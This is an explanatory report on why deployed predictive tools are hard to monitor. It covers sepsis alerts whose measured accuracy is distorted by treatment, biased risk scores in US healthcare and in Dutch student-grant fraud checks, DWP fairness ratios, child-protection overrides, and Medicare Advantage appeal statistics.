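In outcome records, a correct alert looks false if treatment prevented the illness it predicted. Suppose a hospital's model flags 500 of its 10,000 patients. Without an alert, 100 of the 500 would develop sepsis, so the model's true precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 20%. Staff respond and prevent 40 of the 100 cases. The records then show 60 cases among 500 alerts, so the measured precision is 12%.

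The model also appears to miss a larger share of cases than it does. If another 50 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the model caught 100 of 150 cases, or 67%, but the records show it catching 60 of 110, or 55%.

If staff get better at responding and prevent 80 cases, the measured precision falls from 12% to 4%, and the hospital might switch off a model that is preventing sepsis. It would be worse for a supervisor if tired staff started to ignore the alerts. The 40 people who would have been spared would then develop sepsis, and this harm would make the precision appear to improve, from 12% to 20%.

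Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points without changing the model's true accuracy. The measurements then understated the share of cases the model caught by about 40% and its precision by about 65%.

With sepsis, the error can also go the other way, making the model look more accurate than it is. Under a common definition, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff take a sample to test for microbes and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a case, and the alert as correct. If nobody tests or treats a patient who has sepsis, that patient isn't counted as a case, so the model's failure to flag them isn't recorded as an error.

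The four-system study used this definition, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that it could have inflated their results. They point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change when hospitals switched to the new version. That is only partly reassuring, because the original model had already been sending alerts for years, so the comparison cannot show what the recorded rates would have been without any alerts.

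### Withheld alerts, staggered introduction and chart review

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert for a random sample of flagged patients. The model still scores these patients, but staff don't see the scores. In the example above, about 20% of them would develop sepsis, which is the model's true precision. Comparing that 20% with the 12% among patients whose alerts were shown to staff would also show the hospital how much the alerts help.

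But the sample has to be fairly large. To measure a precision of 20% to within 4 percentage points, hospitals would need to withhold about 380 alerts. About 77 of those patients would develop sepsis, and alerts would have prevented about 31 of those cases. If many hospitals pooled their results, each could withhold fewer alerts, but the total number of avoidable cases would be the same.

The ethical objection is that these patients would get worse care than others so that the hospital could check its software. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once clinicians rely on a model and its use becomes standard care. When a model is new, nobody knows whether its alerts help, so a patient who doesn't get one may lose nothing. The original Epic model would have been a good candidate for such a trial because its predictions gave clinicians so little information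 before they acted.

A hospital can lower the risk by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, where the patient is least likely to be ill, but it then learns nothing about the highest scores. It could also run the model silently for a few months before launch. This gives the hospital an accuracy figure that the alerts have not affected, without taking away alerts that staff depend on. But the figure becomes outdated as patients and treatments change, and a hospital may be unwilling to turn the alerts off later to measure it again. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

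In a staggered introduction, hospitals switch the model on at different times, ideally in random order, so none is permanently denied a working tool. The supervisor can then compare deaths or intensive care admissions between hospitals using the model and those still waiting, without having to decide which alerts were right.

Something like this happened by accident with the new Epic version, which the four health systems appear to have introduced at different times between August 2023 and November 2024. A supervisor with their records could have compared the change in deaths after each switch with the change over the same period in systems that had not yet switched. But the systems chose their own dates, and one that was improving its sepsis care in other ways might also have switched early. Assigning the dates at random would solve that problem. The comparison ends once every hospital has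 the model, so it can measure the effect of a launch but not a decline five years later, unless hospitals also stagger each new version.

In a chart review, doctors read a sample of patients' records and judge who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues describe this as the standard for judging automatic definitions of sepsis. Reviewers can find patients whom nobody tested or treated, provided the sample includes people the model did not flag. Chart review is slower than automatic counting, and reviewers should not see the model's scores, which might influence them. It also can't fully solve the problem of prevented cases, because if a patient received antibiotics and recovered, the reviewer has to guess what would have happened without them.

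Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction instead, which adds the prevented cases back:

true precision = measured precision + (cases prevented ÷ number of alerts)

In the example, that is 60/500 + 40/500, or 20%. The 40 is the hard number to estimate. Suppose the hospital treated 300 of every 10,000 patients before it had the model and now treats 500. If treatment lowers the risk for each of the 200 extra patients by 20 percentage points, it prevents 200 × 0.20 = 40 cases.

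In simulations, this method recovered the true figures well. In a real hospital, it would depend on a good estimate of how much treatment helps, but doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make treatment look less effective than it is. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but the Epic model makes dozens. For now, a random sample of withheld alerts would give a supervisor much stronger evidence.

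### What the FDA learns from injury reports

The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, relies heavily on a database of device reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. As with drugs, reporting depends on someone first suspecting the product.

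Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. At one hospital, Epic's original model missed almost twice as many sepsis cases in less than a year as there were reports for the whole set.

Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, made up 63% of the reports. In the table by Babic and colleagues, the four product categories with the most reports make up 82%, which doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. Either way, the database contains little or nothing about most AI devices. It also has no denominator, so a supervisor can't turn the reports on a device into a failure rate.

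The reports lack much of the information a supervisor would need to investigate. All 943 omit the location of the event, 32% omit its date, and 73% do not indicate whether a health professional made the report. Only two reports concern deaths, and the people who reported them did not blame the device. Other reports describe user errors, such as a customer using expired test strips.

A predictive model's errors are often invisible in any one patient, and better forms would not fix this main problem. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. If one patient is healthy, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, since one in five such patients should be. If only 30 of the 100 have the disease, the device is badly wrong, but nobody would report any single case as a malfunction.

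Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a model's training data and the conditions in which hospitals use it, along with checks on its performance. Updates on conditions would show a new mix of patients. To detect concept drift, manufacturers would have to check performance against patient outcomes and allow for the effects of treatment.

### The FDA's plans for monitoring devices in use

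The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in use, what data they rely on and what prompts them to investigate. Comments were due by 1 December 2025. The agency said it was not proposing new rules. It described changes in patients, data and clinical practice as "data drift (or concept drift, or model drift)", which does not distinguish changes a hospital can find in its inputs from those it can find only in outcomes. The FDA did not directly ask how to tell a false alarm from a case in which treatment prevented the illness.

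Two trade associations for device makers opposed new monitoring rules for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They argued that manufacturers already have to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with faulty products under their quality management systems. Those duties should help with faults that users notice, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model has started missing more cases unless the manufacturer also obtains data on patient outcomes.

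ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on healthcare safety, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or budget. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI. These reports may reveal new kinds of failure but will have many of the same gaps as MAUDE.

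*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) counts more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and reports that regulators have no central way to track them in use. Supervisors also have little earlier evidence to compare new results with. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found only three devices that researchers had tested for effects on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

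Even a good system for monitoring devices might leave out Epic's sepsis model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only some of the AI used in healthcare as medical devices. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA's 2022 guidance, since revised, listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model for about four years, and the FDA does not appear to have publicly decided whether that model is a device. If it isn't, Epic has no duty to report the model's failures to MAUDE, and the FDA may have no reason to include the model in ECRI's work.

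## Outcomes by group: a US care-management score and Dutch student-grant checks

Even a perfect count of sepsis cases would give a supervisor only an average. A model can work well for a hospital overall and still fail a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, because those failures barely change the average. To find them, a supervisor needs outcomes by group. In American healthcare, comparing Black and white patients would have looked reassuring because the obvious outcome to compare was the wrong one. For more than ten years, the Dutch student finance agency could not compare groups because it did not know which students belonged to which group.

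### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complicated illnesses. They often use a commercial risk score to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score of this kind. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it was about as accurate for Black patients as for white patients.

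However, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has smaller medical bills, so a model can predict the bills correctly and still underestimate how ill the person is.

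Suppose a group of white patients and a group of Black patients all have the same score (the numbers are invented):

| Average per patient | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the model predicted | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Actual cost the next year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Cost per condition | $2,500 | $2,000 |

Black patients have to be a quarter sicker than White patients to get the same score from this model. A supervisor who checks the scores only against cost would miss this, because that check shows no difference between the groups.

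Cost is a proxy outcome, meaning an easily recorded measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. It was an understandable choice because every hospital has complete billing records. The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the real difference in health may be larger than the recorded one.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, about 290 would go to different people, though the exact number depends on how one measures illness. An incident log would not have helped find the problem, because patients the programme never contacted could not know that it had contacted healthier people.

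### How DUO chose which students to visit

The American researchers knew each patient's race, but DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, had no comparable information about students. DUO paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

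DUO later commissioned the non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit to examine the process. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), or "Preventing bias", gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and ranges from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those on the most basic vocational courses. R2 depends on age and distance from the parents' address, with more points for students who are younger or live closer. R3 adjusts for the student's age in two sets of records and for how long they have lived away. DUO treated scores of 60 or more, out of a possible 180, as high risk.

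This was a fixed set of rules, not a machine-learning model. Officials chose the criteria in 2010 based on experience and common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how they had selected those students.

Staff then worked through a list for each region, roughly from the highest score down, and decided whom to visit. They skipped student houses and had instructions to look for signs such as an address near the parents' home. A young student living with relatives could also move up the list. The lawyer Gülsüm Çekiç told DutchNews.nl (2023) that students from ethnic minorities are more likely to live with a brother or an aunt. An outside firm carried out the visits, after which DUO could reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

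### How the pattern came to light

DUO reported every year on how effective this process was. In 2014, it found misuse by 1,238 of the 3,179 students it selected (38.9%), compared with 3.6% in a random sample. But this success rate could have been just as high if every selected student had come from the same ethnic group, so reporting it did not safeguard against discrimination.

DUO also reviewed the score after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. DUO confirmed that the formula did not use ethnicity or nationality, but it does not appear to have examined whether the formula indirectly disadvantaged any group.

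The evidence came from outside DUO. In June 2023, Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reported on a survey of 70 lawyers. The 32 who shared information had defended students in 376 court cases over the grant, and said that 367 of those students had a migrant background. According to DutchNews.nl, DUO replied, "We don't know what a student's background is". The minister stopped the risk-based selection immediately.

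The survey was a poor measurement because more than half the lawyers gave no information and students who go to court may not be typical. But the result was too lopsided to dismiss. Students with a migration background made up 28% of grant recipients in 2014 and 53% of vocational students receiving the grant in 2019. If the checks were even-handed, then by the reasoning of Dai and colleagues on harm reports, these students must have been about two to three and a half times as likely as the average accused student to appear in the survey.

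DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, so anyone could have raised the question sooner. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency about bias. But the accountancy firm PwC, which investigated for the education ministry, found earlier signals that the ministry and DUO had failed to act on.

### Joining the files through a statistics office

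Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had the missing data on where residents and their parents were born. Before it became involved, investigators worked from surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit had considered public figures for each postcode area, but rejected them because students may not resemble their neighbours.

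DUO instead supplied its files on about 300,000 grant recipients. Statistics Netherlands linked them to data on country of birth and, in May 2024, returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. It withheld results for groups smaller than ten. Studies of rofecoxib linked health records in a similar way, but here neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual's background.

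Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces students with a non-European migration background through the process. These students were born outside Europe or have a parent who was.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
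| Checked, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Checked, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The figure of 2,810 apparently excludes checks with no clear result. Algorithm Audit also prints the 45.5% as 40.5% in one place, but only 45.5% fits the other rows.

The formula rated these students high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the formula was applied. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, and notes that the instructions alone could have caused this disparity. Skipping student houses, for example, shifts the checks towards people who live with family.

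In 2019, the formula rated students with a non-European background high risk 0.9 times as often as Dutch students, partly because DUO had no address for many migrants' parents and the formula put those students in an "unknown" category. Staff still selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as Dutch students. A supervisor who had asked only for the formula's ratings by group would have concluded that the process was fair.

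### Inspectors find fraud where they look

The table's last two rows imply that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the selected students with a non-European background, compared with about 16% of the other selected students. A defender of the old system could argue from these figures that DUO checked too few students with a non-European background.

But cases found through selective checks can't show how common misuse is in each group. Suppose two groups of 10,000 students each include 400 who misuse the grant. Inspectors visit 500 people from group A and 100 from group B, chosen at random within each group. They will find about 20 cases in A and 4 in B, so A makes up 83% of those caught although misuse is equally common in both groups. If the agency then bases its risk scores on the people it caught, it will send even more inspectors to A. Lucas Haitsma, who studies algorithms and discrimination,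 warned in DutchNews.nl that such conclusions "will only intensify your tunnel vision".

Relative to the size of each group, DUO found misuse about 22 times as often among students with a non-European background as among other recipients. More frequent checks account for a factor of about 6, which leaves a factor of nearly 4 to explain. These students may have misused the grant more often. Staff may also have picked cases from this group that were more obviously suspicious, or inspectors may have judged its members more harshly. DUO lost a quarter of the court cases, so its findings were not always sound. Algorithm Audit attributes the high number of findings largely to excessive checking, but accepts that the data cannot show whether the groups differed in how often they misused the grant.

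Random checks could have answered that question. If every student is equally likely to be visited and inspectors treat everyone alike, the share of misuse found in each group is an estimate of the true share. DUO had made random checks to estimate how much money it was losing, and found misuse by 14 of 387 students in 2014 and 11 of 293 in 2017. These samples were too small to compare groups. About 85 of the 387 students in 2014 would have had a non-European background, and at the average rate only three of them would have misused the grant.

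If the true rates were 6% in this group and 3% among everyone else, DUO would have needed a random sample of about 2,000 students for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It selected nearly 25,000 students between 2012 and 2023, so making one in ten of those selections at random would have been enough.

The small samples did reveal a problem with the score. In 2014, 14% of the high-risk students in the sample had misused the grant (7 of 49), compared with 2% of the rest (7 of 338). In 2017, 2% of the high-risk students had misused it (2 of 111), compared with 5% of the rest (9 of 182). That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the score. Between the two samples, the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education, so DUO was now scoring mainly vocational students. DUO had considered changing the formula in 2015 but left it as it was.

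### Small groups and repeated comparisons

DUO's two random samples also show how easily a small group can cause a false alarm. Each sample included 24 students aged 15 to 18. None of those in the 2014 sample had misused the grant, but two of those in the 2017 sample had (8.3%). Algorithm Audit's test found this rate significantly higher than the 1.3% among students aged 21 and 22 (1 of 76).

Yet if the youngest students misused the grant at the overall rate of 3.8%, a group of 24 would contain no cases about 39% of the time and two or more about 23% of the time, so neither year's result is surprising. Algorithm Audit also compared five age groups in pairs, making ten comparisons a year and twenty in all. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average, and Algorithm Audit reported one significant difference.

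A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the twenty comparisons would need a p-value below 0.0025. The result for the youngest students has a p-value of about 0.04 on Algorithm Audit's main test and about 0.14 on an exact test designed for small numbers. Algorithm Audit sensibly decided that age gave too inconsistent a signal to justify risk scoring. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, so a supervisor should choose a few important groups in advance instead of testing every group.

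### Repaying everyone

The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October, a court threw out the evidence from one student's check because of how DUO had selected the student. The education ministry expected other courts to do the same, and announced in a letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment demand from the risk-based checks. This affected about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, or €61 million with administration. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken privacy law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*.

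Repayments began in September 2025. A second letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), added compensation of €2,000 plus interest for students whom DUO had penalised and €500 for those who had only received a visit. The ministry expects this to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to continue until 2030. Some of the money will go to people who did misuse the grant, because DUO has no lawful evidence left to identify them.

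By late 2024, DUO was choosing students for checks at random, though it exempts some vulnerable groups. If Statistics Netherlands links the results of these checks to data on students' migration background, they should eventually show whether misuse differs by background.

### Privacy law and people's reluctance

European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, so an agency may be unable to collect the data it needs to check for discrimination. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how the two laws interact.

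Joining files through a statistics office avoids much of this difficulty, because the deployer never receives the sensitive data. But it works best in a country with good population records, and auditors who think of a new question have to request new totals. They also have to use the statistics office's categories. Statistics Netherlands counts the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch, so Algorithm Audit could not examine how DUO treated them.

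Holstege and colleagues tested a method that needs no data on protected groups. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to find ones that a model treats very differently, then tests the differences on held-back data. In DUO's 2014 records, it found a cluster of about 35,000 students, many of them vocational students living near their parents. DUO's formula had rated half of this cluster high risk, compared with 3% and 19% of the other two clusters.

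That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula gave extra points for exactly those characteristics and the software largely rediscovered them. The researchers could connect the cluster with migration only by using the totals from Statistics Netherlands, from which they estimated that 41% of the cluster's members had a non-European background. A supervisor could still use the method to decide where to look when a model is too complicated to read.

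Many people also prefer not to answer when asked directly. They may reasonably fear that an agency investigating fraud will use the answer against them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) asks benefit claimants optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics. It analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the people its fraud model had flagged did so. Linking existing records avoids low response rates but gives people no say in how the state classifies them. Returning only totals limits what anyone can do with that classification.

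### Which ratio counts as fair

People also disagree about what a fair result is. Suppose 10% of claims from group A and 5% from group B are fraudulent. A model flags 20% of A's claims and 10% of B's, catching all the fraud, and half of its flags in each group are correct. A flagged claim is then equally likely to be fraudulent in either group, which is one definition of fairness. But the model wrongly flags about 11% of A's honest claims and 5% of B's, so it fails another definition, which requires those rates to be equal. When fraud rates differ, a model that makes mistakes generally can't meet both definitions.

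Holstege and colleagues compared how often DUO's formula rated each group high risk, because European discrimination law concerns a rule's effect on a group. They also had little choice, because DUO knew whether a student had misused the grant only if it had checked that student. A supervisor can ask for data before deciding which measure to use. The number of people, flags and confirmed cases in each group, plus checks on a random sample, would let anyone calculate the measure they prefer.

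The DWP published two such measures in July 2025. Its machine-learning model looks for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. If the model flags a request, an official decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025 and reports how often the model flagged each group, and how often officials then refused payment, relative to a comparison group:

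| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. New York City's audits of hiring tools use similar ratios. The model flagged people aged 66 or older 49 times as often as the comparison group, but this older group made up only 0.1% of the data, so the exact figure means little.

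The DWP regards a result as good if both ratios point the same way. By that rule, it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, but concerned about the results for non-UK nationals and claimants over 45. It decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. It concluded that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination.

The rule is too lenient, because both ratios for couples are below 1 even though the model is much worse at judging couples than single people. It flagged couples almost as often, but officials confirmed those flags only a quarter as often. If half the flags on single people were correct, only 12% of those on couples would be. The ratios for non-UK nationals show the conflict between the two ideas of fairness. A flag on a non-UK national was about as likely to be right as one on a UK national, but the model wrongly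 flagged at least 2.27 times as large a share of non-UK nationals' requests.

The DWP has some of the evidence that DUO lacked. It sends officials a random sample of requests that the model considers low risk, mixed with high-risk ones, without telling them which are which, so they are less likely to refuse a request just because the model flagged it. The sample also shows how much fraud the model misses. But the DWP has published only an overall result from it, that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. If the sample is large enough, a breakdown by group would show whether fraud is more common among the groups the model flags most.

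The DWP told Parliament that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns but did not release the results, as Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. An internal analysis became public only after the group obtained it through a freedom of information request. It showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

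The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, made its own enquiries and saw classified information. In August 2026 it reported that it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). DUO's formula did not use nationality or anything similar either.

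## Overrides and reversed decisions: child-protection screening and Medicare Advantage denials

The DWP's fraud model only flags requests, and an official decides whether to pay. A supervisor could check this safeguard by the rate at which officials override the model, but that rate is hard to interpret. A low rate can mean that the model is good or that reviewers approve whatever it produces, and a high rate can mean that the model is bad or that reviewers distrust a good one. The override counts in banks' returns to the ECB have the same weakness, as did California's disengagement reports.

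Suppose two offices each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a model:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 45 | 10 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 230 |

Both offices report an override rate of 5%. Staff in office A catch nearly all the model's mistakes. In office B, only 20% of the overridden recommendations were wrong, the same share as among all recommendations, so staff did no better than if they had picked cases at random. Office B would have made fewer mistakes by following the model every time. To tell the offices apart, a supervisor has to know which recommendations were wrong, including those among the 950 that staff accepted.

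### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study this. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, call workers and their supervisors decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In the tool's first version, one model predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and only a supervisor could decide against one.

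For about the first year and a half, some scores were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports on which staff were free to decide either way.

Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, and 43% of the mistaken ones, by not investigating the case. They could therefore spot some of the mistakes, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with about 45% of all cases. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because most wrong scores were close to the right ones.

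Staff did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. These later decisions support the workers' judgement without relying on the model's own score, although county staff made them too.

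The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the recalculated score, but that difference doesn't show whether a child was in danger. Some scores differed because information changed as a case developed, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed and could look up a family's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If they don't, the safeguard will weaken as experienced staff leave. The override rate might then fall slowly, just as it would if the model were improving.

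An override rate also doesn't measure how much a model influences people. Before the county had the tool, staff investigated 58% of the cases that the tool would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the cases with that label, so most of the later agreement would have happened anyway. The tool's net effect was about 13 extra investigations per 100 cases.

An override log also records agreement when a caseworker ignores the score and happens to reach the same conclusion. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match a score.

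### How overrides changed the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines how Allegheny's overrides affected the gap between Black and white children. It compares the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

| Share of children in each group | Black | White |
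|---|---|---|
| The tool alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Staff declined to investigate, against the tool | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Staff investigated, against the tool | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Staff investigated in total | 61.8% | 52.8% |

(Cheng and colleagues print 29.5% instead of 19.5%, but only the lower figure fits their totals.)

Staff overrode the tool, in either direction, for about 35% of Black children and 37% of white children. The overrides mostly spared Black families an investigation, while for white families they slightly more often led to one. As a result, the gap in investigation rates between the groups was 9 percentage points instead of 20. A supervisor who compared only the override rates would miss this effect, so supervisors also need to know the direction of each override.

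The county then told the researchers that some of the data contained errors and supplied a better version. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis and found a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff using it. The main finding, that staff narrowed the gap, still held, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children and staff were correct for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

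As with sepsis alerts, acting on a score can distort its measured accuracy. A child is more likely to go into foster care if the county investigates, so an investigation can make a high score look correct.

The county has never let the tool decide alone, so a comparison with the period before the tool may be more useful. In the corrected data, the gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced (7.8 points) as afterwards (7.1 points). Rittenhouse (2026) used the tool's introduction to estimate its effect and found that the tool reduced the gaps in investigations and removals from home. A field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), compared child-protection decisions with and without access to a risk score, and found that access narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a tool can narrow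 the gap when staff treat it as advice even if it would widen the gap if it decided alone.

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 call workers and supervisors in July 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the new allegation. In one case the score was 20, but the caseworker did not want to open an investigation because the child was already in custody. The score may have been right about the family's risk, so it would be a mistake to count this override as a model error. Workers who agree with the tool don't always have confidence in it, either. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that organisational pressure also affects how much workers rely on the score.

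In November 2018 the county introduced a second version, which uses birth records and no longer uses public assistance data. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, describes the tool as still in use but doesn't identify the current version. All the override figures above come from the first version, so they don't measure how well staff catch the current version's mistakes.

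### Why appeals don't give the error rate of denials

An insurer also overrides an earlier decision when it reverses a refusal after an appeal. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people entitled to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Nearly all of them require prior authorisation, or advance approval from the insurer, for some care.

The health research organisation KFF analyses the figures that insurers send to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest national totals:

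| Prior authorisation in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Reversed in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

It is tempting to conclude that four in five denials were wrong. But nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, and they may be very different. If we call a denial wrong when an appeal would reverse it, the error rate is

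e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that people appeal, r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed. The first term is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. Nobody knows u. The error rate is 9.3% if u is zero and 97.8% if u is 100%, so the published figures are compatible with anywhere from 380,000 to about 4 million wrong denials.

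Guessing u narrows the answer, but the answer depends heavily on the guess. The error rate would be 27% if u were 20%, and 45% if u were 40%. Doctors may appeal mainly the denials they expect to get overturned, which would make u low. But some patients with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may not know they can, which would raise u.

The range is even wider for insurers with few appeals. People appealed only 1.6% of denials by Kaiser, and 51% of those appeals succeeded, so Kaiser's error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2%.

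Even 9.3% is a minimum only if every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that a request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. If that explained half the reversals, the minimum would fall to 4.6%. A Medicare Advantage insurer may also be more willing to reverse a denial because any denial it upholds on appeal automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

A supervisor should be equally careful with trends. If an insurer made it harder to appeal, so that only the strongest cases went ahead, the number of reversals could fall and the reversal rate could rise without any change in the original decisions.

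### The lawsuit over nH Predict

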